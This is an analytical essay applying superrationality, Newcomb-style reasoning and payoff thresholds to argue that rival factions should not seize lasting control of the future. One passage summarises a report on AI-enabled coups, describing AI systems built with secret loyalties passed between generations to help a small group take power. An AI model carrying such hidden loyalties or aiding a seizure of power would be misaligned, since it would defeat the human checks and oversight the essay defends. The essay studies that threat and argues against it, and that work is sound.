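# Correlated decisions among rival factions as a reason not to seize power

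## What the argument says and where it comes from

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will follow. The simplest treatment assumes that other people's choices are fixed, whatever the agent decides. That looks doubtful when the other people face the same problem and think about it in the same way, because whatever conclusion one of them reaches, the rest will probably reach too. Several writers have used this to argue for cooperation, first between players in a game and later between groups with opposed values. The argument about power is that a group able to take lasting control of the future should hold back for the sake of its own values, because by choosing to seize control it would in effect be choosing for its rivals to do the same.

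A faction is a group with shared values that decides as one and could try to take control. For example, one faction might be devoutly religious and another secular, each sure that its values are the right ones. Each could make a bid for permanent control, but neither can see what the other is about to do or expects a second chance. Seizure means taking lasting control over the future without the consent of the other factions, so winning an argument or an ordinary election does not count. Restraint means forgoing seizure without disarming or giving up the right to defend oneself and to bargain.

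Suppose one of the two factions scores the four possible outcomes by its own values. The numbers are invented for illustration. The rival has a table of the same shape, scored by the rival's values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival tries to seize |
|---|---|---|
| Faction holds back | 60 | 10 |
| Faction tries to seize | 100 | 20 |

The argument for restraint then runs as follows, with the test that each line has to pass.

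1. The rival factions reason alike. A faction starts to test this when it describes its choice in terms that fit its rivals as well as itself. It has to come back to the matter later, to allow for rivals who are much weaker or stronger, or who think differently.
2. Because they reason alike, they will probably choose alike. Here the faction must estimate the correlation, meaning how much likelier a rival is to hold back if the faction itself holds back than if it seizes.
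3. All holding back is better for each faction than all seizing. The faction tests this by valuing the outcomes, which in the example come to 60 and 20.
4. So each faction should hold back, for its own sake. Whether this follows depends on the choice of decision theory, because one faction's restraint does not cause the other's.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help a small group take control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone. They could also build in secret loyalties that pass from one generation of systems to the next, or keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design and hacking for themselves. Forethought concludes that a single person might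 manage a coup this way, even in an established democracy, and might then stay in power indefinitely. The conclusion rests on scenarios and on systems far more capable than those of 2025, so it shows that the danger is plausible but does not measure it. Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, so several factions could have the opportunity in the same period.

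### The prisoner's dilemma and superrationality

The table has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if neither does. In the usual story, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to testify against the other. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker with naming it. For the two factions, defecting means seizing power. If the rival holds back, seizing scores 100 and restraint scores 60. If the rival seizes, seizing scores 20 and restraint scores 10. Each faction therefore scores higher by seizing whatever its rival does, but if both seize, they get 20 each instead of the 60 each they would get if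 both held back.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, did not accept that reasoning. In his June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to answer C for cooperate or D for defect, and that answer would be their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would collect $95. The friends could not consult one another, there was only one round, and each was to try to earn as much money as possible for themselves. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph telling the players to disregard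 feelings of morality and guilt and rely on reasoning alone.

Hofstadter thought reasoning alone favoured C. If the problem has a correct answer, everyone who reasons well will find it, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. A player who sees this can rule out every mixed result. Either all the rational players choose C and get $57 each, or all of them choose D and get $19 each. Hofstadter called reasoners superrational if they reason well and also take into account that the others are reasoning in this way and know the same of everyone else. Superrationality is the idea that reasoners who know they think alike should choose as if all will choose the same. Two superrational factions would therefore ignore the 100 and the 10 in the table, which require them to choose differently, and compare 60 with 20.

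One of the friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the obvious objection that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' answers as fixed, in which case D pays more. Hofstadter replied by imagining the other players' answers in sealed envelopes on the desk. Someone who writes 49 for the division problem, then spots the mistake and changes it to 39, also changes their estimate of what the envelopes contain, though the contents stay the same. Similarly, a player who finds the case for D compelling has learned that similar players probably found it compelling too. Hoping to be the only defector therefore makes little sense among people who think alike. Hofstadter compared it to wishing that a friend with exactly your taste in music would go to the concert you have decided to miss and tell you how it was, when that friend will choose the same concert as you.

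This reply answers the charge of magic, but it does not establish that players should cooperate, and most of the twenty friends defected. Even if like-minded players will all give the same answer, that answer could be D. To get to C, a player has to treat the shared answer as something to select by comparing $57 with $19. Hofstadter conceded that "choice" was a misleading word here, since nobody chooses what 507 divided by 13 is. Someone who agrees with him about the symmetry can still deny that it gives a reason to cooperate, and decision theorists disagree about whether it does.

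He also asked whether players might do better by leaving the decision to a die. If both players in the two-person game cooperate with the same probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which is highest when *p* is 1, so both should always cooperate. For the two factions, with *p* as the probability of holding back, the expected score is 20 + 70*p* − 30*p*². This is also highest at *p* = 1, where it equals 60, but that is only slightly more than the 55 a faction could expect from a one-sided seizure with even odds of being the winner or the loser (the average of 100 and 10). If the score for winning alone were 120 instead of 100, that average would be 65, which is more than mutual restraint offers. Two superrational factions would then do slightly better, at 60.5 each, if each rolled its own die and seized power one time in ten. Superrational factions choose whichever shared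 policy gives each the highest expected score, and that policy is complete restraint only for some sets of scores.

Thinking alike can also spread doubt. Bob Wolf, a mathematician and one of the defectors, invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice until a player wavers slightly and realizes that the other nineteen, being similar, are probably wavering too. Somebody is then likely to push, which is a good reason to push first. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones. Factions in the same position could talk themselves into seizing power through the same reasoning about similarity that was supposed to restrain them.

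### From players to factions

Hofstadter already had groups in mind. When he collected the columns in 1985, he introduced them by complaining about opposing belief systems "so similar as to be nearly interchangeable", whose adherents cannot see the symmetry. His main example was the United States and the Soviet Union. Different values do not in themselves block the reasoning. The players in his letter also wanted different things, since each wanted money for themselves, but they shared the structure of the problem and a way of thinking about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to the question of seizing power in a 2004 thought experiment about rival programmers of a powerful AI.

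Paul Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013) made the extension to groups explicit. Christiano was arguing against altruistic projects that try to shift society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals or about God, in the hope that the new values would eventually govern how society uses its resources. He thought such a project would not be particularly desirable even if it could succeed. People with different values can each spend their resources on increasing the total or on increasing their own share, and all of them would much prefer that everyone work on increasing the total. Behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know which position they will occupy, each should expect to receive some of the gains from a larger total.

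The intuition behind this comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Christiano imagines being able to do a confederate serious harm for one's own gain, when the confederate has a similar opportunity. He then supposes that the confederate is a perfect copy of oneself, created some number of seconds ago and living independently since, and asks how many seconds must pass before one should defect. He also considers cases where the confederate has no such opportunity, or has already chosen in plain view. These cases, he says, challenge simple accounts of decision theory, and working through the mathematics led him to take the alternatives seriously. He concluded that he "would often cooperate on the prisoner's dilemma without a realistic hope of reciprocation", and he thought the same reasoning applied to groups of people, perhaps even more strongly.

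An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argued that spreading one's values often matters more than reducing the risk of human extinction. Its author later added a note disowning any part that encouraged defection in many-player prisoner's dilemmas, and credited Christiano's post, whose argument he had at first resisted. He still supported helping people work out what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments, which he said they should welcome. He objected to pure self-promotion because it uses up resources that could have gone to projects that benefit everyone.

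Thirteen years after Christiano's post, Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Considerations for growing the pie*, used the same passage to argue against seeking power. He and some friends had been comparing projects that enlarge the total with a project that would enlarge their friends' share, and at first they had mostly missed several general considerations against the latter. He lists the decision-theoretic one first and quotes Christiano at length for it. He adds that our behaviour may be correlated with that of aliens in other universes, partly because they may be simulating us. A 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld had developed the idea of cooperating with such distant agents. Stein-Perlman counts preventing a takeover, whether by humans or by AI, as a way to enlarge the total. He also allows that claiming some share for oneself may be right, and that one should at least reciprocate where that is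 relevant, which leaves room for defence and bargaining. He writes of the decision-theoretic consideration, "I don't know how strong it is but it might be very strong."

Christiano was writing about advocacy, where the losing side can try again, whereas a successful seizure of power ends the contest. That makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so a judgment that advocates do better by cooperating does not automatically apply to factions that might take control for good. Christiano also asks how long he and a copy of himself would have to be apart before defection became reasonable, and leaves the answer open. A religious and a secular faction were never copies of each other, and they have had centuries to develop different habits of thought.

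One reader replied to Stein-Perlman's post that, in their experience, the people who reach the top are often those who persuade everyone else to work for a larger shared gain while arranging to take all of it. The reader preferred mechanisms that make this difficult, such as free software licences, which prevent a project's leader from keeping for themselves what the contributors built. The objection doesn't dispute the argument's logic, but it affects how a faction should judge whether a rival reasons as it does, because a rival's mere claim to be superrational is no reason to expect restraint.

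### Two other reasons to hold back

Restraint has older and more familiar defences that are easily confused with this one. One is that a faction may be wrong about its values. Stein-Perlman makes this point separately, near the end of his list, where he says that giving power to one's friends is less like empowering the champions of truth than like empowering thoughtful peers who may go on disagreeing about important things. A related defence is that the decision does not belong to any one group, however good its values. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* holds that it is morally imperative for a small subset of humanity not to decide directly how the future goes. Neither defence depends on what rivals do, so a faction could accept either even if it had no rivals. A faction with complete confidence in its values and in its right to impose them could reject both. The two factions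 described at the start have that confidence, but the argument from correlation is still meant for them.

The other familiar reason is that rivals will retaliate. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit each of them because a player who defects today suffers for it tomorrow. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in the repeated game, was among the friends who received Hofstadter's letter. He saw no reason to cooperate when there was only one round, and he defected without a qualm. Seizing power resembles the single round more than the repeated game. Rivals can punish an attempt that they see coming or one that fails, but once a faction has lasting control, nobody can retaliate.

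Doubt about one's values and fear of retaliation both lower the scores in the table's bottom row, and enough of either would make seizing power unattractive even if the rival's choice were unrelated to the faction's own. Correlation changes the probability of each column but leaves the scores the same. The faction should think its rival more likely to hold back if the faction itself holds back than if it seizes power.

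## Describing the choice so that every faction faces it

A faction can treat its own decision as evidence of what its rival will do only if it describes the choice in a way that applies to both of them. If a religious faction describes its choice as whether to found a permanent theocracy, its decision is no evidence of what its secular rival will do, because the rival faces no such choice. Both factions face the choice if it is described as whether to take control without the other side's consent.

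People make this kind of translation every day. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the example of Anna, who has hurt her right arm and bandages it with her left. Someone who has watched her will expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to use his right. Describing Anna's choice as "use the arm that isn't hurt" rather than "use the left arm" captures her reason, so it carries over to Bob. Oesterheld argues more generally that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about what people who don't share that reason will do.

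Oesterheld compares the task to finding the maxim of an action in Kant's ethics, where you have to state the principle you are acting on before asking whether everyone could act on it. Nobody knows precisely how to identify that principle, and there may be no single right answer. He thinks the question of which decisions are correlated probably does have a right answer, but finding it would take a full theory of how to decide and how to form beliefs. A faction therefore has to identify the reason it is actually acting on and ask whether its rival has that reason too, rather than pick whichever description it likes.

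### Four descriptions

Here is what happens in the running example if both factions apply the same rule.

| Rule | What the two factions do | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| Install my values | Both try to seize | 20 |
| Seize if one's values are correct | Both try to seize, since both are confident | 20 |
| Seize if one can | Both try to seize, if both are able to | 20 |
| Hold back unless attacked | Both hold back | 60 |

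"Install my values" sounds attractive only if "my" refers to the same faction no matter who is acting. The religious faction would be delighted if everyone worked to install religious values, but the secular faction has no reason to join in. The two can share the wish to install their own values, but if both act on it, both try to seize power.

In practice, a faction following the rule "seize if one's values are correct" will seize if it is sure, because it has no independent way to check its values. Even if the religious faction is right, it gains nothing from being right, because the secular faction is just as sure and also tries to seize power. The rule also penalises doubt. If only one faction has reservations, it holds back and scores 10 while the confident faction takes 100. The future then goes to whichever faction questions itself less, which is a poor way to find the correct values.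 A defender of the rule could add a test of correctness that both factions accept, but then the factions could settle the matter by applying the test, and neither would need to seize power.

General wording is not enough to make a rule worth sharing. "Seize if one can" has no names in it, and both factions can apply it as written, but when only one is able to seize power, the rule gives that faction everything. Whether a faction that knows it is ahead should care about this is a separate problem.

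"Hold back unless attacked" leads to 60 as long as both sides mean the same thing by an attack. If each counts the other's military preparations as an attack, two factions that intend only to defend themselves can end up fighting for control. "Attack" therefore has to cover the same conduct by either faction. An actual attempt to seize power would count, but gaining members or building better defences would not.

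### Advice for a rival

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about rival programmers offers a way to describe the choice that fits both sides. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI be built to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agree. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over what goes into the AI at the start.

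People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His short answer was that they would bungle it, as well-intentioned university researchers would. For the longer answer, he supposed that they were good enough to succeed and kept all of al-Qaeda's moral views, but feared making a mistake that would spoil a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies. One of them suggests imagining an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, asking what advice they would give him so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam, and then following that advice themselves. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but another replies that he would never take that advice. If they find advice general enough for him to accept, they could persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

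Yudkowsky then does the same from his own side, asking what advice he would give the terrorists and following it himself. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present opinions and to work from what he would think if he knew more. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they might want him to look further ahead, to a time when they expect everyone to have seen the light of Islam. Each side can accept the advice while expecting its own values to win. The agreement is therefore fragile, because a side that discovered it would lose might back out. Yudkowsky sees this danger and would sternly warn the programmers against checking that humanity had followed the way of Islam.

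The two factions can try the same exercise. If the secular faction advises its rival to set up a secular state, the rival will ignore it. The religious faction would follow the advice "seize power if you are sure you are right", so the secular faction would never give it. Either faction could both give and follow the advice to hold back unless attacked.

Dennis, another of Yudkowsky's characters, believes that fairness requires him to own the world outright, so he objects to any scheme that gives everyone a say. Yudkowsky tells people who raise this objection on Dennis's behalf that he will delete their names from any advice before he looks at it, so they can't advise him to hand the world to them personally. They can only recommend a general policy on whether to listen to people who claim the world. Even a completely selfish adviser should recommend not listening, since the person who benefited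 would almost certainly be somebody else. The argument is weaker with only two claimants, because an adviser who didn't know which one they were would have an even chance of being the winner, and that gamble is worth nearly as much as mutual restraint (55 against 60).

Deleting names from the description of the choice also rules out milder impositions. One questioner wanted certain rights guaranteed whatever the majority thought, and Yudkowsky replied that writing in his own list of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that the terrorists would say so. Under his proposal, the programmers may refuse to go on or switch the system off, but they may not steer it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he repeats that programmers should not build in whatever they happen to think are good ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism. This is a problem for a secular faction that wants only to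 make freedom of conscience permanent. It may see that guarantee as the bare minimum for everybody, while its rival sees it as secular rule. Yudkowsky's own proposal is open to a similar complaint. He concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and a group that launched such a system without the other factions' consent would arguably be seizing power, however even-handed the system was.

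Like superrationality, this exercise looks for an answer that has to work for both sides. Hofstadter also expected the other side to reach the same answer, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim this about his programmers. He follows the advice because he fears errors he cannot see in himself and doesn't want to be "a jerk". A faction could hold back for those reasons even if it were certain that its rival would seize power, and it would then score 10.

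When Yudkowsky considers whether rival projects would get along, he first excludes those run by Dennises and those not cautious enough to suspect they might be flawed. He then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He doesn't know, but he thinks they could agree not to care. The exercise can give a faction a good description of its choice, but the faction still needs separate evidence that its rival will choose the same way.

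### Clauses that exempt oneself

A faction that accepts all this might still look for a loophole, such as the rule "hold back, but seize power if you are the faction that read this argument". The rule names no faction, but if only one has read the argument, only that one may seize power.

Oesterheld discusses a cruder version, in which a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate unless your name is Dennis." The other players don't care about Dennis's welfare, so they have no reason to adopt his policy. But they have interests of their own, and if Dennis exempts himself because he would gain by it, he should expect another player, Dana, to exempt herself for the same reason. The reason that carries over from one player to another is the wish to be the only one defecting. If both factions act on it, they end up with 20.

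The clause about having read the argument is harder to dismiss, because reading it can change what a faction decides. If the rival has read it too, the clause exempts both factions and both seize. If the rival has never come across this way of thinking, the faction's restraint, so far as it rests on the argument, is no evidence that the rival will hold back. The faction should account for that when it estimates the correlation, as a reason to think it is low. It should not also write an exemption into the description, because the exemption would apply even to a rival who reasons in exactly the same way.

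Factions can make exceptions for themselves without noticing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post about superrational cooperation with distant agents, introduces "superrationalizing" for cases where you think you are following one rule but are actually following another. In the post's example, a group has priorities that most other groups happen to share. Its members decide that everyone can reason roughly and support whatever is popular, and they expect others to do the same. But rough reasoning appeals to them because it favours them, and groups with unusual priorities don't have that reason to adopt it. Those groups may be tempted by a rule that favours them instead, such as taking special care that no minority loses out.

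The same thing can happen with restraint. Suppose the religious faction holds back because its members have more children and it expects to outnumber its rival within a century. The secular faction has no such reason to wait. The religious faction would be wrong to treat its patience as a sign that the secular faction will be patient too, even though both could describe the choice in the same words. The Center on Long-Term Risk post similarly argues that people who commit to a bargain because they have a good feeling about being on the winning side can't expect the same commitment from people who lack that feeling.

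Yudkowsky's exercise suggests two tests for a clause that a faction is tempted to add.

- Would an adviser working for the rival write the same clause?
- Would the faction accept the clause if the rival wrote it?

An exception for whoever has read the argument fails because no faction would accept it from a rival who had read the argument too. "Seize if one's values are correct" passes the first test, since an adviser to a confident rival might write it, but fails the second, since no faction would accept it from a rival that was sure of being right. An exception for being attacked passes both. Other clauses need rewording to pass. The secular faction might want an exception for rivals who force people to worship, while an adviser to the religious faction would write one for rivals who forbid worship. Both might accept an exception for rivals who imprison people over their beliefs. They could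 still disagree about when it applies, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a clause will work.

It also matters how a faction arrived at its description. Yudkowsky considers what programmers should do if their first attempt at a fair procedure fails, and he would allow them about three tries. Choosing the best of three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. But searching through workable procedures for one that suits you especially well is gerrymandering, and he thinks people should be extremely reluctant to go through as many as sixteen, which would be 4 bits. A faction that has drafted sixteen versions of "restraint" and kept the one that favours it has done much the same, even if each draft looks impartial.

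### When each side has its own idea of a fair share

Even if both factions adopt "hold back unless attacked" without exceptions, they still have to decide how to share the future. The religious faction may have three times as many members and think shares should be proportional to membership, while the secular faction thinks each side should get half. Either faction can propose its principle in good faith.

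*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Two players must settle on one of two arrangements, and both get nothing if they pick different ones. Under arrangement B the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. Under arrangement S each gets 2. Someone who wants the largest total will choose B, which gives 5 rather than 4, while someone who wants to do the best for the worse-off player will choose S, which gives that player 2 rather than 1. A third standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two payoffs. The product is 4 under either arrangement, but someone using this standard will prefer to toss a coin to choose between them, because the expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5.

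All of these standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the players would not change how anyone ranks the outcomes. If the payoffs were mirror images, say 3 and 2 under one arrangement and 2 and 3 under the other, every standard would recommend a coin toss. The standards conflict because the payoffs are asymmetric, and real factions will differ in size, resources and how easy their values are to satisfy.

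Asymmetry makes the problem worse when there are many possible settlements. Oesterheld describes three players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and can send each other pieces. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes them equally. If we count a player's less-preferred cake as 1, their starting cakes are worth 3, 3 and 1. One redistribution raises these values to 5, 4 and 2. Another gives the second player both strawberry cakes and splits the vanilla between the others, which raises them to 4, 8 and 2. Everyone gains either way, but the first player does better under the first redistribution and the second player under the other. Oesterheld observes that it is unclear who deserves how much. Picking the standard of fairness that suits you best is another way of exempting yourself,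 and he warns that if you weight the settlement towards your own values, you should expect people who reason like you to weight it towards theirs.

Stastny and colleagues also trained learning programs separately and then paired them to test what happens when programs with different standards meet. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the programs typically cooperated with partners they had never trained with. In games with several possible settlements, they did slightly worse with such partners when both used the same standard, and much worse when they used different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some programs treated a partner's attempt to follow a different impartial standard as defection and punished it. Giving the programs a set of acceptable standards and letting them switch helped a great deal, and coordination failed only when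 the two sets had nothing in common. The games were simple, and each program had access to the other's payoffs. Play was also repeated, which gave the programs time to detect a disagreement and adjust, whereas two factions deciding once, in secret, would not have that time.

Restraint has to mean forgoing seizure while the bargaining goes on, whether or not a faction expects to get what it considers its fair share. A rival that asks for more than the faction thinks fair has not thereby attacked anyone. Suppose each faction would score 70 under its own idea of a fair split and 50 under its rival's. If each resolves to hold back only if it gets its own split, neither will be willing to meet the other's condition. They may then both try to seize power and get 20 each, although either split would have given each of them at least 50. The condition fails the second test above, because neither faction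 would accept it from the other.

A faction can still refuse some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11. A second player who insists on 1 and 11 can't appeal to any impartial standard, since the total is lower, the split is less equal and the worse-off player gets less. A faction might reasonably agree to consider any settlement that some impartial standard supports and reject the rest. But in the experiments, a program that accepted two standards ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. A flexible faction facing a stubborn one would probably get 50 rather than 70, and it should allow for that when it values a shared settlement.

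## What restraint must be worth, and how much correlation it needs

A faction that adopts "hold back unless attacked" still has to ask whether holding back serves its own values better than trying to seize power. It scores mutual restraint at 60 and a mutual attempt to seize power at 20, but it cannot be sure that its rival will choose as it does, so it also has to consider the outcomes in which their choices differ. Game theorists label the four scores as follows.

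| Outcome | Symbol | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faction seizes alone (the "temptation") | T | 100 |
| Both hold back (the "reward") | R | 60 |
| Both try to seize (the "punishment") | P | 20 |
| Rival seizes alone (the "sucker's payoff") | S | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as the faction, whichever choice that is. Holding back then has an expected score of *p*R + (1 − *p*)S, which here is 10 + 50*p*. Seizing has an expected score of *p*P + (1 − *p*)T, or 100 − 80*p*. With even odds of a match, seizing wins by 60 to 35. If a match is 90% likely, restraint wins by 55 to 28. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, set the two expressions equal and find that restraint is better when

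*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

In the running example, the threshold is 90/130, or about 0.69. T − S is the amount at stake when the choices differ, and R − P is the amount at stake when they match. In a prisoner's dilemma, T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1. A rival who matches the faction only half the time is therefore never similar enough. Doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change the threshold.

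A faction that expects to get its own idea of a fair split, worth 70, needs only a 64% chance of a match. If it expects to give in to a stubborn rival and get 50, it needs a 75% chance.

Fischer and Savranevski point out that these scores differ from the usual expected scores, which start from the chance that the opponent will cooperate or defect. Here the faction's own choice changes what it expects of the rival. Under some decision theories, a faction should not evaluate its options this way, so the threshold has no bearing on what it should do.

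### Allowing for the rival's general inclination

Using a single *p* assumes that the rival is as likely to match a seizure as to match restraint. But a rival that is peaceful by temperament might hold back 80% of the time regardless of what the faction chooses. It would then match restraint 80% of the time and seizure only 20% of the time, and the faction's choice would be no evidence of what the rival will do. A better measure separates the rival's general inclination from its tendency to decide as the faction does.

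Biologists have a model that does this. In Iyer and Killingback (2020), *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, each organism meets one of its own type with a fixed probability and otherwise meets a random member of the population. To apply this to factions, let the rival choose as the faction does with probability *ρ*, and otherwise hold back with probability *b*, the base rate of restraint. If the faction holds back, the chance that the rival does too is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*b*. If the faction seizes, it is (1 − *ρ*)*b*. The difference between them is *ρ*, so *ρ* is the correlation as defined at the start. Restraint is better when *ρ* exceeds

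*ρ*\* = [*b*(T − R) + (1 − *b*)(P − S)] / [(1 − *b*)(R − S) + *b*(T − P)].

When the rival's choice is fixed, the advantage of seizing is 40 if the rival holds back and 10 if it seizes. The top line is the average of these two advantages, and the bottom line is that average plus R − P.

| Base rate *b* | Correlation needed | Chance the rival holds back if the faction does | Chance the rival holds back if the faction seizes |
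|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The last two columns give the probabilities at which the faction would be indifferent. In the middle row, a match is 69% likely either way, so the two formulas agree.

Counterintuitively, the required correlation rises with the base rate of restraint. A faction that estimates the correlation at 0.35 should hold back if it thinks its rival is generally aggressive and seize power if it thinks its rival is generally peaceful. This is because a faction that holds back loses 40 points if its rival also holds back, but only 10 if its rival seizes power, since most of the future is then already lost. When a faction is motivated more by fear of its rival than by the gains from exploiting it, trust lowers the required correlation instead.

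The study of altruism among relatives uses the same kind of measure. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* defines an index of how strongly like tends to meet like and shows its connection to Hamilton's theory of kin selection, on which natural selection can favour helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. The organisms in these models are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect and don't deliberate, so although the same arithmetic applies to the factions, the formula's usefulness in biology is no evidence that a deliberating faction ought to follow it.

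### Why Newcomb's problem asks for so much less

Discussions of correlated choice often start from Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone, or also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor expected you to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Your choice cannot affect what the predictor did, but if you treat it as evidence of the prediction, a very weak correlation between the two is enough to favor leaving the thousand.

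Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. Each of his prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other declines to take theirs. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If *r* is the value of $1,000 divided by the value of $1,000,000, declining has the higher expected value once the average reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. With Lewis's payoffs (T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is zero), the threshold formula also gives 0.5005.

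In Newcomb's problem, a prediction barely better than a coin toss is enough reason to leave the thousand dollars, because the million is so much larger. The factions' prizes are much closer in size. Seizing power is worth 25 points more to a faction than restraint, averaged over the rival's two choices. The rival's restraint is worth 65 points to the faction, averaged over the faction's own two choices. The ratio is about 0.385, so the factions face something like a Newcomb's problem with $385,000 in the transparent box. Someone who would leave the thousand dollars because of a slight correlation could therefore, without contradiction, seize power in the running example.

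Lewis made a similar point in a footnote. If the payoffs make *r* high enough, given how reliable the prediction is, taking the thousand is rational on every conception of rationality. Lewis himself would have taken it however reliable the prediction was.

### A faction that wants as much of the future as it can get

We have not yet explained why mutual restraint should be worth 60 rather than 50 or 90. One way to work out the scores is to start with a faction that values resources linearly, so that twice as much of the future is twice as good. We score the whole future at 1 and none of it at 0, so T = 1 and S = 0, and assume for now that the two factions are equally strong.

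If both hold back, each can expect half the future, improved by whatever they gain from dealing with each other. Write this as R = (1 + *g*)/2, where *g* is the gain from compromise. If both try to seize, each has an even chance of winning what the fight leaves behind. Write this as P = (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is the damage from conflict. The threshold then simplifies to

*p* > 2 / (2 + *g* + *d*).

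If compromise adds nothing and conflict destroys nothing, the threshold is 1. Even a faction certain that its rival will do as it does is indifferent, because half the future for sure is worth the same to it as an even chance of the whole. If compromise adds a fifth (*g* = 0.2) and conflict destroys three-tenths (*d* = 0.3), a match must be at least 80% likely. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which barely changes with the base rate (0.59 when *b* is 0.2, 0.61 when *b* is 0.8).

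Rescaling the running example's scores so that 10 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1 puts it in the same terms. The gain from compromise is then only 0.11, while the damage from conflict is 0.78, so most of the case for restraint comes from how much a fight would destroy. A faction that accepted the other numbers but expected a fight to destroy only 30% of the prize would need a match to be 83% likely instead of 69%.

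For many things people want, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose value grows with the square root of resources. Half the future is then worth 0.71 of the whole, while an even chance of the whole is worth 0.5, so the faction prefers to share even if trade adds nothing and fighting destroys nothing. The table compares this with linear values and with values that grow as the square of resources. The last column is for a case where compromise makes each half as useful as 60% of the future and conflict destroys 30% of all resources.

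| How value grows with resources | Match needed with no gain and no damage | Match needed with gain and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 83% | 74% |
| Linear | 100% | 80% |
| Square | No match is enough | 90% |

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of someone who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the available matter would give them a brain worth only a quarter as much as the largest possible one, so they would rather gamble on getting all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

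Returns can diminish faster than the square root. A religious faction might want only a secure region in which to practise its faith, and it would score 1 whether it shared the future or ruled it. It gains nothing by seizing power if its rival holds back, so its only motive for seizing is fear of the rival. The more it trusts the rival to hold back, the more reason it has to do the same. If a fight would give it an even chance of security, the correlation needed to justify restraint falls from 0.44 to 0.17 as the base rate of restraint rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

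A faction's ordinary wants may no longer determine its choice when the prize is the entire future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that once people are extremely rich, they will have satisfied the wants that level off and will spend mainly on those that don't, such as a desire for ever more shrines to their own image. A bargain made now might satisfy each faction by securing its basic wants, but a later one would be mostly about the wants with no limit. Giving the religious faction a secure region may take few resources, but if it wants as many worshippers as possible, it belongs back in the linear row of the table.

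### What a compromise could add

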